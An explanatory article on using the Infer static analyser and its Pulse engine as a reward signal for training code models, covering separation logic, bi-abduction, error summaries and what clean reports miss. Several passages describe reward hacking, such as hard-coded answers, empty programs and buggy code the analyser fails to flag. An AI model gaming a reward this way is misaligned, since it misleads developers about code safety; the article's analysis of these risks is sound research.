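# Bi-abduction static analysis as a training signal for AI-written code, and whether models learn to game it

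## Why train code models with a checker that is not learned

A code model is a large language model that writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of code and prose. Developers then adjust it on programs it writes itself, which requires a way to tell good programs from bad ones. Most run the programs against tests or ask another model to judge them. A static analyser, which examines code for bugs without running it, could score the programs instead, using rules and logic that people designed rather than a network trained on examples. Software companies already run such tools on human code every day, so the scores would cost little. Infer, an open-source analyser from Facebook (now Meta), is a natural candidate because it follows memory through chains of procedure calls, where many serious bugs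 in C and C++ arise.

### The training loop

In each round of this later training, the model writes several programs for one programming task, and a scorer assigns each program a number. Developers can discard the programs with poor scores and train the model to imitate the rest. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the score becomes a reward and each update makes high-reward programs more likely. This repeats over thousands of tasks, so any feature of a program that raises the reward tends to become more common, whether or not the designers wanted it.

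Many developers now use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to update the model, a method that *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) traces to Shao and colleagues (2024). GRPO samples a group of programs for the same task and compares each program's reward with the group's average, which removes most of the need for a second network to estimate how well a typical attempt would do. In a group whose rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a program with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

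If every program in a group earns the same reward, the formula sets every advantage to zero and the model learns nothing from that task. All-or-nothing tests often have this effect on hard problems. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a study on competitive programming tasks, points out that a missing print statement or a stray space can fail a whole program, so a reward of 1 for passing everything and 0 otherwise gives almost no gradient. The formula also divides by the standard deviation, which gives a rare verdict a large positive or negative advantage. Suppose an analyser passes seven programs out of eight (reward 1) and flags the last (reward 0). The seven each get an advantage of about +0.38, and the flagged one gets −2.65. If the flag is a false alarm, meaning the reported bug cannot happen, the update pushes the model strongly away from sound code.

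### Three memory bugs

C leaves the management of memory to the programmer. A program requests a block with `malloc`, returns it with `free`, and refers to it through a pointer, a variable that holds an address. A null pointer holds no valid address, and a program that tries to read or write through one normally crashes. This fragment, adapted from Infer's *List of all issue types*, contains such a null dereference:

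```c
struct person { int age; };

int get_age(struct person *who) {
    return who->age;
}

int null_dereference(void) {
    struct person *joe = NULL;
    return get_age(joe);    /* get_age reads through a null pointer */
}
```

`get_age` works correctly when its caller passes a valid person. The bug comes from how `get_age` and its caller interact, so a tool that examines only one of them finds no evidence of it.

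A memory leak occurs when a program loses its last pointer to a block without returning the block:

```c
void memory_leak(void) {
    int *p = malloc(sizeof(int));
    if (p) *p = 42;
}                           /* p disappears, and nothing can free the block */
```

One leaked integer does no harm. A server that leaks on every request eventually runs out of memory.

In a use after free, the program returns a block and then goes on using it:

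```c
int use_after_free(void) {
    int *p = malloc(sizeof(int));
    if (!p) return 0;
    *p = 42;
    free(p);
    return *p;              /* this block may already hold something else */
}
```

The C standard does not define what happens here, so the procedure may return 42, return some other number, or crash. Attackers exploit such bugs to read or overwrite data. A test that calls `memory_leak` will pass, and a test of `use_after_free` may pass on one machine and fail on another.

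### What each kind of scorer can detect

| Scorer | What developers must supply | What it can detect | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Inputs with expected results, and a safe place to run code | Wrong answers and crashes on those inputs | Faults on all other inputs; most leaks |
| Learned reward model | Labelled examples for training the scorer | Faults like those in its examples, even in code that does not compile | Unfamiliar faults |
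| Language-model judge | A prompt and a capable model | Potentially anything a reader could notice, including a misunderstood task | Hard to say in advance |
| Proof checker | A formal specification, often with help for the proof | Any breach of the specification, on any input | Requirements that the specification omits |
| Static analyser | Code that compiles, for a tool like Infer | Certain types of bug, including on paths that no test runs | Whether the program does its job; bugs beyond its rules or reasoning |

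Tests measure whether a program works, which is what most users want first, and Masud and colleagues recommend them as the main reward wherever running code takes few resources. Developers can also compile a program with a sanitizer, which checks memory accesses as the program runs, but only on the paths that the tests take. Models can also learn to exploit tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reviews cases of this, including programs with the expected answers hard-coded.

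A learned reward model is a network trained to score code without running it. *RM -RF* (2026) describes models that grade a program line by line, and one that predicts memory use from the source text alone. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses such a network to decide whether generated code is vulnerable. These scores depend on how the network was trained. Masud and colleagues list the recurring failures of learned scorers as reward hacking, in which the code model finds ways to raise its score without improving the code, and calibration drift, in which the scores slowly lose their relation to quality. A language-model judge, which is a general model prompted to judge the code, carries the same risks, although it can explain its verdict and detect when a program solves the wrong problem.

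Proof checkers give the strongest verdicts but require the most input, because someone must first state in a formal language what memory each procedure may touch. *CNnotator* (2026) uses a language model to write these specifications for C functions in a language named CN, then tests each one on 100 generated memory states. Some safe functions have no valid CN specification, because C programs can access memory in ways too complex for CN to express. A reward that treated a missing specification as evidence of a bug would therefore penalize some correct code.

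Static analysers need no tests or specifications, and each report identifies a line and a type of bug, but they can miss many bugs. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran two Python analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, on AI-written solutions to a security benchmark of 140 tasks. The analysers flagged at most 5.6 percent of the programs that worked but were insecure. This figure does not transfer to Infer, which analyses memory across procedures, while Semgrep and Bandit mostly match local patterns in the text of a program. But it does show that code cannot be presumed safe just because an analyser reports no bugs.

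Even lightweight static checks can carry some training signal. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models of seven to eight billion parameters with GRPO, using five different rewards one at a time. One reward came from running tests and another from static checking, which examined the programs without running them. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, the scores were:

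| Model | Before training | Static-check reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.884 | 0.854 | 0.915 |
| Seed-Coder | 0.848 | 0.854 | 0.848 |
| DiffuCoder | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.591 |
| Dream-Coder | 0.701 | 0.738 | 0.683 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to tests, and they report that it cut training time by up to half for some models. Their accuracy results support that conclusion only weakly. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Seed-Coder solved one more than before and Dream-Coder six more, while Qwen2.5-Coder solved five fewer. HumanEval also measures whether programs give correct answers, so it cannot show whether they contain fewer of the faults that the checker looks for. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) offers more direct evidence on code quality. Its reward combined several static tools into one quality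 score, and human experts who assessed the resulting code found it better.

### Where Infer comes from

Infer grew out of university research on separation logic, a mathematical logic for reasoning about one small part of a program's memory separately from the rest. Cristiano Calcagno of Imperial College London, Dino Distefano of Queen Mary University of London and Peter O'Hearn of University College London worked on automating this reasoning through a series of prototypes, which led to bi-abduction. Bi-abduction infers both the memory that a piece of code needs but does not yet have and the memory that it leaves untouched. This lets an analyser treat each procedure separately and reuse the results, which makes very large programs practical to analyse.

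The researchers founded a company, Monoidics, in 2009. Facebook bought it in 2013 and released Infer as open source in 2015. By then Infer was checking changes to Facebook's mobile apps as developers submitted them for review, and posting its findings as comments on the code. When it announced the release, Facebook reported a fix rate (the share of reports that developers act on) of around 80 percent. That is encouraging for a training signal, but the figure comes from professional programmers changing an established codebase, and a model may make a different mix of mistakes.

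Infer was originally meant to prove that code was free of certain errors. According to *Outcome Logic* (2024), a theoretical work on program reasoning, it turned out to be more useful for finding bugs, partly because some proofs required too much computation and partly because the code did contain bugs. A failed proof is weak evidence of a bug, since proofs can fail for other reasons, so the Infer team built a new engine, Pulse, on a different logical basis. Pulse reports an error only when the conditions for it hold regardless of the input, according to Infer's *Pulse* page. Version 1.3.0 of Infer removed the original bi-abduction checker and directs users to Pulse. Training a model with a current version therefore means using Pulse, and results from the older engine may not apply to it.

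### What the absence of learning is meant to buy

Advocates of non-learned checkers expect them to give the same verdict every time on the same code, to explain each bug readably, and to leave the model no judge it could persuade. All three claims need testing.

Static analysers can give different results on the same code, although Masud and colleagues describe scores from tools as deterministic. In *An Extensive Empirical Study of Nondeterministic Behavior in Static Analysis Tools*, Miao, Mordahl and colleagues (2025) found results that changed from run to run in 8 of 12 popular open-source analysers. Infer has also had this problem. In *Detected non-deterministic results when --jobs is not set to 1*, a GitHub user, AnnabellaM (2024), reported analysing the encryption library OpenSSL five times under each of 20 configurations of Infer 1.1.0. Some configurations gave differing results, all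 of them running more than one job in parallel. A maintainer called this a known issue that later fixes had reduced, and warned that recursive code, in which procedures call themselves, might still cause it. Learned models are not always less consistent. In experiments by Lunghi and colleagues, a model on a local machine gave identical output on every run, while models reached over the internet varied even with random sampling switched off. Much depends on how developers run the scorer. It is safer to claim only that a frozen version of an analyser, run with one job, should vary little over months of training. Developers can check this by scoring the same programs twice.

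Infer accompanies a report with a trace, a readable sequence of the steps that lead to the error. A trace doesn't always show whether the error can happen, though. In a comparison of Infer with simpler tools, Facebook engineers discuss a possible null dereference in OpenSSL, reported by Infer's old engine, whose trace had 61 steps through eight procedures and six files. After several hours they still did not know whether the error could happen, although an OpenSSL developer did change the code. Nobody will read millions of traces during training, so their practical value is in audits, where a person samples the rewards and checks what the model was rewarded for.

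A language-model judge reads comments and variable names along with the code, so a confident remark that a pointer is never null could sway it. Infer translates the program into an intermediate language before analysing it, so such a comment has no effect. A model can still raise its score without writing better code, for example by submitting an empty program, which contains no memory errors. Lunghi and colleagues found a gap between score and security even without training. When they passed analyser reports to models during generation, the share of working programs without reports rose significantly in all 12 comparisons on one benchmark, but a separate security assessment confirmed a significant gain in only two. Reinforcement learning would directly reward models for eliminating reports, over many thousands of updates.

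Whether Infer belongs in a training loop therefore depends on two things. The first is whether its signal is good enough to train on, given the bugs it misses and the false alarms it raises in generated code. The second is whether the signal stays good under optimisation, or the model learns to write buggy code that Infer does not flag.

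## How the analysis works through code one procedure at a time

The null dereference in `get_age` appears only when an analyser considers the procedure together with its caller. Infer examines each procedure by itself and stores a procedure summary, which records the states the procedure may start from and the states or errors that result. When Infer later analyses a caller, it uses the summary in place of the procedure's code. Without summaries, it would have to examine a widely used procedure again for each caller, and analysing large programs would take too long. To produce a summary, Infer needs a way to describe small pieces of memory and a way to work out which pieces a procedure needs without looking at its callers.

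### Describing memory in pieces

Separation logic describes memory with formulas. The basic formula, $x \mapsto 5$, is read "$x$ points to 5" and describes a memory with exactly one cell, at address $x$, containing 5. The formula $\mathsf{emp}$ describes a memory with no cells. The separating conjunction, written $*$ and pronounced "and separately", joins descriptions of memory that do not overlap. So $x \mapsto 5 * y \mapsto 7$ describes a memory with exactly two cells, and $x$ and $y$ must be different addresses. No memory fits $x \mapsto 5 * x \mapsto 7$, because the same cell would have to be in two separate parts of memory. An ordinary "and" adds facts about values, as in $x = \mathsf{null} \wedge \mathsf{emp}$.

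Separation matters because two pointers in C can hold the same address. A write through one then changes what the program reads through the other, so a proof about one pointer normally has to cover every other pointer that might share its address. The separating conjunction rules out this sharing.

Separation logic describes what code does with triples of the form $\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}$. If the code $C$ starts in memory that fits the precondition $P$, it commits no memory error, and if it finishes, the memory fits the postcondition $Q$. For example, the triple for freeing a block is $\{x \mapsto -\}\ \texttt{free(x)}\ \{\mathsf{emp}\}$. Before the call there is one cell with any contents, and afterwards there is none. The frame rule extends triples to larger memories. From $\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}$ it derives $\{P * F\}\ C\ \{Q * F\}$, where $F$ describes memory that $C$ leaves alone. A one-cell description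 of `free` therefore works in a program with millions of cells. Infer's introduction for users, *Separation logic and bi-abduction*, calls this local reasoning, meaning that a specification should cover the memory that the code accesses and omit everything that stays the same.

### The bi-abduction question

When the analyser reaches a call, it has a description $A$ of the current memory and a summary with the callee's requirement $G$. The two rarely match. $G$ may require cells that $A$ lacks, and $A$ usually contains cells that $G$ does not mention. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, in *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction*, a 2011 journal article that expands a conference paper of 2009, reduce the mismatch to one question. Given $A$ and $G$, find $M$ and $F$ such that

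$$A * M \vdash G * F.$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "entails", so every memory that fits the left side also fits the right. $M$ is the anti-frame, the memory that the call requires and the caller does not yet have. $F$ is the frame, the memory that the call leaves untouched. Abduction is the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for inferring a hypothesis that would explain something, and the prefix "bi" refers to searching for two unknowns at once.

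Take a procedure `swap(x, y)` that exchanges the contents of two cells. Its summary has the precondition $x \mapsto a * y \mapsto b$ and the postcondition $x \mapsto b * y \mapsto a$. Suppose a caller reaches `swap(x, y)` with two cells, $x \mapsto 3 * z \mapsto 0$. The question is then

$$x \mapsto 3 * z \mapsto 0 * M \;\vdash\; x \mapsto a * y \mapsto b * F.$$

Both sides have a cell at $x$, so $a$ must be 3, and the two descriptions of that cell cancel. The right side has a cell at $y$ that the left side lacks, so $M = (y \mapsto b)$. The left side has a cell at $z$ that the right side lacks, so $F = (z \mapsto 0)$. With these values, both sides describe the same three cells. The analyser can now compute the memory after the call by joining `swap`'s postcondition to the frame, which gives $x \mapsto b * y \mapsto 3 * z \mapsto 0$. It has also inferred that the caller must itself receive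 a cell at $y$.

Some bi-abduction questions have several answers. If the memory contains $x \mapsto 3$ and the callee needs $y \mapsto 3$, the missing piece could be a second cell at $y$ or the fact that $x$ and $y$ are the same address. The algorithm of Calcagno and colleagues chooses the second cell, because considering every possible overlap would multiply the cases and, in their experience, proofs seldom need it. If the program itself compares two pointers, the comparison makes the analyser consider both possibilities. Pulse, Infer's present engine, can also make an extra summary of a callee specialised to a call in which two arguments overlap, a feature listed in Infer's release notes as alias specialization.

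Other questions have no answer. If $x$ is null, no additional memory can supply a cell at address $x$, so a procedure that must read that cell cannot run safely, and an attempt to prove the program safe fails there.

### From code to summary

The analyser applies bi-abduction at every step of a procedure. It proceeds as follows:

1. It analyses callees before their callers, starting with procedures that call nothing else. Basic operations such as reading, writing, `malloc` and `free` have built-in summaries.
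2. It gives a name to the initial value of each parameter, assumes $\mathsf{emp}$ for the rest of memory, and executes the procedure symbolically. That is, it goes through the statements updating a formula, where a computer would update actual memory. At a branch it follows both directions and records the condition for each.
3. At every operation or call, it solves the bi-abduction question for each case in the relevant summary. It sends $M$ back to the precondition of the procedure under analysis and carries $F$ forward with the result of the call.
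4. At the end of a path, it stores the accumulated precondition together with the final state or error. These pairs form the summary, which it uses whenever a caller reaches the procedure.

Calcagno and colleagues illustrate the accumulation with a procedure that frees two list nodes:

```c
void free_both(struct node *x, struct node *y) {
    free(x);
    free(y);
}
```

The analyser begins with $\mathsf{emp}$, which describes empty memory. The first `free` needs a cell at $x$, so the analyser adds $x \mapsto -$ to the precondition. After the call, memory is empty again. The second `free` needs a cell at $y$, so the analyser adds $y \mapsto -$ too. The finished precondition is $x \mapsto - * y \mapsto -$, and the postcondition is $\mathsf{emp}$. Nobody wrote this specification. Because the separating conjunction $*$ requires two different cells, the specification excludes the call `free_both(p,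 p)`, which would free one block twice.

The analyser does not have to start over when it finds that $y$ is needed, because by the frame rule the first `free` would have behaved the same with one more cell present. This saves much repeated work on a long path through a procedure.

The analyser can add a missing condition to a procedure's precondition only if it can express the condition in terms of values that existed when the procedure began. Suppose a procedure runs `y = f(x); g(y);`, where `g` requires a nonzero number and the summary of `f` allows any integer as its result. Given that summary, no condition on `x` guarantees that `y` is nonzero, so the original analysis finds no specification for the procedure, even if the actual code of `f` never returns zero.

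The order of analysis need not be fixed in advance. If an analyser reaches a call whose target has no summary yet, it can pause, analyse the target, store the result and resume. The analyses of mutually recursive procedures would have to wait for each other, so Calcagno and colleagues analyse such procedures together.

### Re-analysis after a change

A summary depends on the procedure's own code and on the summaries of the procedures it calls, but not on its callers. Suppose `main` calls `load` and `save`, and `load` calls `parse`. If a programmer edits `parse`, its summary may change, and so may those of `load` and `main`. The summary of `save` remains valid. If the programmer edits only `main`, the other three summaries remain valid.

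Infer can therefore keep summaries in a database between runs. Its manual describes one option that removes all summaries that depend on a changed procedure, directly or through a chain of calls, and another that analyses changed files incrementally. Removing all dependent summaries is more cautious than re-analysing only the edited procedure, which would be enough if its new summary matched the old one.

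Incremental analysis made Infer practical for code review, where results must arrive in minutes, and it should help in training for the same reason. If a model writes one procedure for an existing project, the analyser can reuse the project's unaffected summaries for every attempt and needs to process only the new procedure and any code that depends on it. Because it analyses procedures separately, it can also fail on one complicated procedure and still produce useful summaries for others, which Calcagno and colleagues call graceful imprecision.

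### From proving safety to proving bugs

The original analysis over-approximates, meaning that its summaries cover every behaviour a procedure can have from the states in the precondition but may also include impossible ones. Loops make this difficult. If a loop frees a linked list one node at a time, the analyser finds that it needs one node on the first pass, two on the second, and so on, possibly forever. Calcagno and colleagues prevent this by generalising. When one node points to another, the analyser replaces both with a list of unspecified length and checks whether that description covers further passes.

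Generalising a precondition in this way is a guess and can be wrong. A loop that advances two nodes at a time without checking in between is safe only for lists of even length, but the generalised description does not record whether a length is odd or even. The analysis therefore has a second phase, which runs through the procedure again from each candidate precondition, without adding to it, and discards every candidate that fails. On a set of small list-processing programs, this produced a safe precondition for all but one, a program that merges lists, for which the second phase discarded all 30 candidates.

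A soundness theorem guarantees that, under its model of program execution, a procedure with a surviving summary commits no memory error when it starts from any state that fits the summary's precondition. A missing summary may mean only that the analyser guessed badly, as it did with the merge program, so Infer needed rules for which failed proofs to report to developers. Infer's developers tuned these rules using feedback from programmers, but Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* that the rules had no clear formal foundation. Several of these researchers, including O'Hearn, worked at Meta.

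Their own analyser, Pulse-X, still infers missing memory but under-approximates, meaning it covers only behaviours that can really happen. Its summaries use a different triple, $[p]\ C\ [\epsilon : q]$, where $\epsilon$ is either *ok* for normal completion or *er* for an error. The triple is valid if the code can reach every state in $q$ from some state in $p$. It comes from incorrectness separation logic, which is designed to prove that bugs are present rather than absent.

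A single assignment shows the difference:

```c
r = (n > 0) ? 1 : 2;
```

An over-approximate result must include both 1 and 2, and it may be as loose as "$r$ is at least 1". If later code would fail when $r$ is 7, an analyser using that loose result might raise a false alarm, since $r$ can never be 7. An under-approximate result may leave out possibilities but cannot add any. It may include only $r = 1$ and leave out the other branch, but it cannot be "$r$ is at least 1", because that allows values $r$ never takes.

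Loops are much easier to handle when the goal is to prove that a bug exists, because the analyser needs only one finite execution that reaches it. Pulse-X therefore tries a limited number of loop iterations and paths, and drops the rest. It doesn't need descriptions of lists of any length or a second phase to check guesses, but it doesn't report bugs beyond its limits. Pulse has similar limits, which users can adjust.

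The change of logic also reverses the entailment in bi-abduction. In the over-approximate analysis, $A * M$ must entail $G * F$, so that the callee can handle every memory the caller may have. In an under-approximate analysis, $G * F$ must entail $A * M$, so that the analyser applies a summary only to memories the summary covers. In the `swap` example, both sides describe the same cells, so the same $M$ and $F$ work in either direction.

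### What remains of bi-abduction in Infer

Infer's documentation can mislead a newcomer about which of these analyses it runs. According to the changelog, Pulse replaced the old checker as the default memory engine sometime after version 1.1.0. Version 1.2.0 deprecated the old checker, and the checker's documentation page, *Biabduction*, said it would be removed in the next release. The *List of all checkers* for version 1.3.0 includes Pulse but no bi-abduction checker. Yet Infer's page on Pulse still describes the replacement as gradual and unfinished, and the introduction to separation logic still presents the older method as the basis of the tool.

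Pulse keeps the overall design. It analyses one procedure at a time, works out the conditions under which each outcome occurs, stores them in a summary, and applies the summary wherever the procedure is called. Le and colleagues describe Pulse as a sibling of Pulse-X, a research tool. Their article explains the steps of the analysis in far more detail than Infer's user documentation, so it is the better guide to why Pulse reports an error, although Pulse and Pulse-X are not identical.

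Infer's manual describes Pulse's reasoning as under-approximate and disjunctive. Disjunctive means that it keeps possible cases separate instead of merging them. An experimental option adds over-approximate reasoning, and version 1.3.0 extended it with an operation that merges cases. Both are off by default. A merged description can include states that no execution reaches, so developers who choose Pulse because the errors it reports should be real have reason to leave merging off, or at least to measure false alarms again after turning it on.

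### A worked example

Le and colleagues demonstrate the method on two short procedures. In C, they look like this:

```c
void set(int **y, int v) {
    int *z = *y;
    *z = v;
}

void foo(void) {
    int **x = malloc(sizeof(int *));
    if (!x) return;
    *x = NULL;
    set(x, 1);
}
```

`set` receives the address of a pointer, follows it to a second address, and writes a number there. `foo` allocates a cell, stores a null pointer in it, and passes the cell to `set`. `set` then tries to write 1 through the null pointer.

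The analyser starts with `set`, because `foo` calls it. Let $Y$ and $V$ be the initial values of `y` and `v`. Nothing is known about memory, so the state is $\mathsf{emp}$. (Le and colleagues also represent each variable as a cell, which the formulas here omit.)

The statement `int *z = *y` reads the cell at address $Y$. The built-in summary for reading has three cases: the address has an allocated cell, the address is null, or the program has already freed the cell. Incorrectness separation logic has a formula for a freed cell, $Y \not\mapsto$. The original separation logic drops such a cell from its description, but to prove a use after free, an analyser needs a record that the program freed it. Since the current state excludes none of the three cases, the analyser follows each one.

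In the successful case, reading needs $Y \mapsto W$ for some content $W$. The current state supplies nothing, so the anti-frame is $Y \mapsto W$ and the frame is empty. The analyser adds $Y \mapsto W$ to the precondition of `set` and records that `z` now holds $W$. In the other two cases it adds $Y = \mathsf{null}$ or $Y \not\mapsto$ to the precondition, and the path ends in an error.

The statement `*z = v` writes to address $W$, again with three cases. If $W$ is null, the write fails. The current state does not settle whether $W$ is null, so the missing piece is the fact $W = \mathsf{null}$, and the frame is the untouched cell $Y \mapsto W$. The analyser sends the missing fact back to the start of `set`. It treats an allocated cell and a freed cell at $W$ in the same way. The summary of `set` now has five entries:

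| Memory when `set` begins | Outcome |
|---|---|
| $Y = \mathsf{null}$ | Error: the read goes through a null pointer |
| $Y \not\mapsto$ | Error: the read uses freed memory |
| $Y \mapsto W \wedge W = \mathsf{null}$ | Error: the write goes through a null pointer |
| $Y \mapsto W * W \not\mapsto$ | Error: the write uses freed memory |
| $Y \mapsto W * W \mapsto W'$ | Normal completion, with $Y \mapsto W * W \mapsto V$ |

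The analyser then processes `foo`, again starting from $\mathsf{emp}$. On the path where `malloc` succeeds, `x` holds a new, non-null address $L$. After `*x = NULL`, the memory is $L \mapsto \mathsf{null}$. At the call `set(x, 1)`, the analyser substitutes $L$ for $Y$ and 1 for $V$, and compares the current memory with each entry in the table.

Only the entry $Y \mapsto W \wedge W = \mathsf{null}$ fits. $L$ is neither null nor freed, which rules out both errors in the read. The address stored at $L$ is null, and a null address cannot belong to a cell, whether allocated or freed, which rules out the last two entries. For the entry that fits, the anti-frame is $\mathsf{emp}$: the current memory already contains everything needed to trigger the error. The analyser therefore stores this summary for the failing path:

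$$[\mathsf{emp}]\ \texttt{foo()}\ [\mathit{er} : \exists L.\ L \mapsto \mathsf{null} \wedge L \neq \mathsf{null}]$$

The analyser obtained this result without analysing the body of `set` again. Its error trace leads from `foo` to the call `set(x, 1)`. The precondition is empty, so the error does not depend on anything a caller of `foo` does.

### Which errors to report

Four of the five entries for `set` are errors, but none of them is a good reason to report `set` itself. An even simpler procedure has the same problem:

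```c
void deref(int *x) {
    *x = 10;
}
```

Pulse-X infers a true error summary for `deref`, $[x = \mathsf{null}]\ \texttt{deref(x)}\ [\mathit{er} : x = \mathsf{null}]$. But much C code relies on the caller to pass a valid pointer, and developers would soon ignore a tool that reported all of it. Le and colleagues call the error in `deref` latent because it occurs only under some calls, whereas a manifest error can occur however the procedure is called. Pulse-X stores latent null dereferences in the summary and reports them only if some caller makes them manifest.

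The condition behind a latent error need not concern a null argument. This example simplifies one from Infer's documentation:

```c
void store(int n, int *p) {
    if (n > 0) p = NULL;
    *p = 42;
}

void caller(int *p) {
    store(1, p);
}
```

`store` dereferences a null pointer when `n` is positive. A caller that always passes zero and a valid pointer will never trigger the error, so Pulse does not report it in `store`. `caller` passes 1, which makes `n` positive whatever pointer `caller` received, so Pulse reports the error there.

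Formally, a valid error summary $[p]\ C\ [\mathit{er} : q]$ describes a manifest error if, from every possible starting state, at least one execution of $C$ ends in an error that fits $q$, perhaps with other memory present. One failing execution from each state is enough, and the logic lets `malloc` succeed or fail on any call, so a procedure that writes to a new block without checking for null has a manifest error even if `malloc` almost never fails in practice. Training on such reports would reward a model for adding these checks everywhere. Developers who do not want that can set a Pulse option to assume that `malloc` never returns null.

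An analyser cannot test every starting state one by one. Le and colleagues prove that an error is manifest if its summary meets four conditions that a program can check directly:

1. The precondition $p$ is equivalent to $\mathsf{emp} \wedge \mathsf{true}$, so it asks nothing of the caller's memory or values.
2. Some state satisfies the result $q$.
3. Every memory address in $q$ is existentially quantified, which means that the summary requires some address to exist without fixing which one.
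4. The conditions on values in $q$ can hold whatever the values of the remaining free variables and whichever addresses the program allocates.

The last two conditions exclude errors that seem independent of the caller but are not. For example, a procedure might allocate a block and fail only if the block's address equals the value of a global variable `x`. If `x` already points to an allocated block, `malloc` cannot return that address, so the error cannot occur. Condition 3 excludes a summary that uses `x` itself as the new block's address, and condition 4 excludes one that gives the address a new name and then requires it to equal `x`. Condition 4 also excludes an error that occurs only when `x` is 7.

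The summary of `foo` meets all four conditions. Its precondition is $\mathsf{emp}$, a memory with one cell containing null satisfies its result, $L$ is existentially quantified, and every allocated address is different from null. The actual tool applies a slightly looser version of the first condition, in which a precondition may also say that parameters and global variables exist, as long as it does not restrict their contents. Checking conditions 2 and 4 is NP-complete and could be very slow in the worst case, but Le and colleagues found the checks efficient in practice.

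These definitions support what Le and colleagues call the true positives property. If a procedure in a complete program has a manifest error, then either the program never reaches the procedure, or some execution starting at `main` ends in an error. This holds because a manifest error can occur from every starting state, including whatever state the program is in when it reaches the procedure.

The theorem applies to complete programs, which have a `main` procedure and no calls to procedures whose code is missing. It also assumes a formal language without recursion, and summaries of basic operations that describe what a real machine does. Pulse-X handles unknown functions and arithmetic differently from this model, so it can still raise false alarms. Generated code is often a fragment with no `main`. For a fragment, the theorem shows only that a complete program that runs the faulty procedure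 can fail, not that anyone will ever run that procedure.

Pulse does not use exactly the criterion that the theorem covers. Consider a procedure that frees its argument and then writes to it:

```c
void h(int *x) {
    free(x);
    *x = 2;
}
```

This is clearly a bug, but the error summary for the write requires $x$ to point to an allocated cell at the start. If the caller had already freed $x$, the program would fail at `free` and never reach the write. The summary therefore breaks condition 1. Le and colleagues define a relaxed criterion that lets the precondition require allocated memory, but not freed memory, and keeps the other three conditions. This makes the error in `h` reportable. They report that Pulse adopted a slightly relaxed version of their criterion, but they prove the true positives property only for the strict one. The theorem therefore explains Pulse's design but does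 not guarantee that each of its reports is a true positive.

Pulse-X reports memory leaks even when they occur only under some calls, because a caller is rarely to blame for a block that the callee loses. It keeps a set of the addresses that the program has allocated and not yet freed, and at the end of each procedure it checks whether the program can still reach each one from the global variables. An address that it cannot reach is a leak, like the integer in `memory_leak`. Pulse-X also reports latent null dereferences in `main`, which has no caller in the program. Pulse appears to treat leaks as Pulse-X does, since its list of issue types has latent versions of null dereference and use after free, but none of memory leak. A generated procedure scored without its callers could therefore lose reward for a leak that occurs only when `n` is positive, yet keep full reward for a null dereference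 under the same condition.

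## What a clean report leaves out

A theorem guarantees that a manifest error reported by Pulse is real, as long as the code satisfies the theorem's assumptions. There is no such guarantee that a program without reports is free of bugs, because Pulse's under-approximate analysis covers only some of a program's behaviours and can miss bugs in the others. Programmers who use Infer in code review can accept this, because every real bug it finds is a gain and they have other ways to find the rest. A training signal that rewards programs for having no reports can reward programs that still contain bugs.

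Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 30 of which have memory bugs, and the analyser flags 10 programs, all correctly. The other 90 earn the full reward, even though 20 of them contain memory bugs.

### Whether a proof-based analysis would help

Infer's original analysis tried to prove programs safe. When it succeeded, a report with no warnings meant that the program had been proved safe. Developers could reward only programs with such a proof.

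Rewarding only programs that the analyser proves safe would cause false alarms. The original analysis found no proof for the list-merging program, so this reward would penalise sound code. It would also favour programs whose loops are easy to generalise, whatever their other merits. Developers could instead let unproved programs pass unless the failure looked suspicious, as Infer did in practice. But then the reward would again favour programs without reports, including some that the analyser tried and failed to prove safe.

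Running both kinds of analysis would distinguish between a proved bug, a proof of memory safety, and no result. Infer's two engines rested on different logics and so could not share summaries, which means that running both would have required analysing each procedure twice. *Outcome Logic* models both engines in one logic and shows that a combined engine could share summaries in many cases. Developers would then know which programs without a reported bug had been proved safe, but they would still have to choose a score for programs with no result.

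### Where the gaps are

With Pulse, silence has several possible causes besides sound code, and two of them can also produce false alarms:

| Gap | Missed bugs | False alarms | Can engineering narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs outside the checked types | Yes | No | New types of bug, yes; wrong behaviour, no |
| Unknown functions | Yes | Yes | Yes, one function at a time |
| Latent errors with no caller | Yes | No | Only if someone supplies callers |
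| Limits on paths and loops | Yes | No | Partly |
| Arithmetic on fractions | Yes | Yes | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
| Assumptions about shared addresses | Yes | No | Largely |

### Bugs outside the checked types

Pulse looks for particular errors, which in C and C++ include null dereferences, leaks, uses of freed memory and uninitialised values. It has no information about what a program is meant to do. This procedure should return the largest number in an array:

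```c
int largest(const int *a, int n) {
    int best = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] > best) best = a[i];
    return best;
}
```

Suppose a function meant to return the largest number in an array starts its running maximum at 0. If every number is negative, it returns 0, which isn't in the array. The function reads only valid memory, so a memory analyser reports no error.

Pulse also does not check for some memory errors. A separate checker, InferBO, looks for accesses beyond the end of an array, such as `int a[3]; a[5] = 42;`, but Infer's manual does not list it among the checkers that run by default. InferBO grades its reports, so developers who turn it on must decide which ones to count. Level L1 is for accesses that must be out of bounds, and L2 is for those that may be, such as an index somewhere between 0 and 5 in an array of three. At L5, the checker has no bounds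 on the index, and false alarms are most likely. Infer may no longer check for division by zero. Its issue list for version 1.2.0 assigns that error to the old bi-abduction checker, which the next version removed, and the documentation for Pulse lists no equivalent.

Developers can add new types of bug. Vanegue, Villard and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Termination Proving*, extended Pulse to detect programs that run forever. Their tool looks for a loop that returns to a state it has already been in, with the same conditions in force, as in this example:

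```c
int x = 1, y = 0;
while (x) y++;
```

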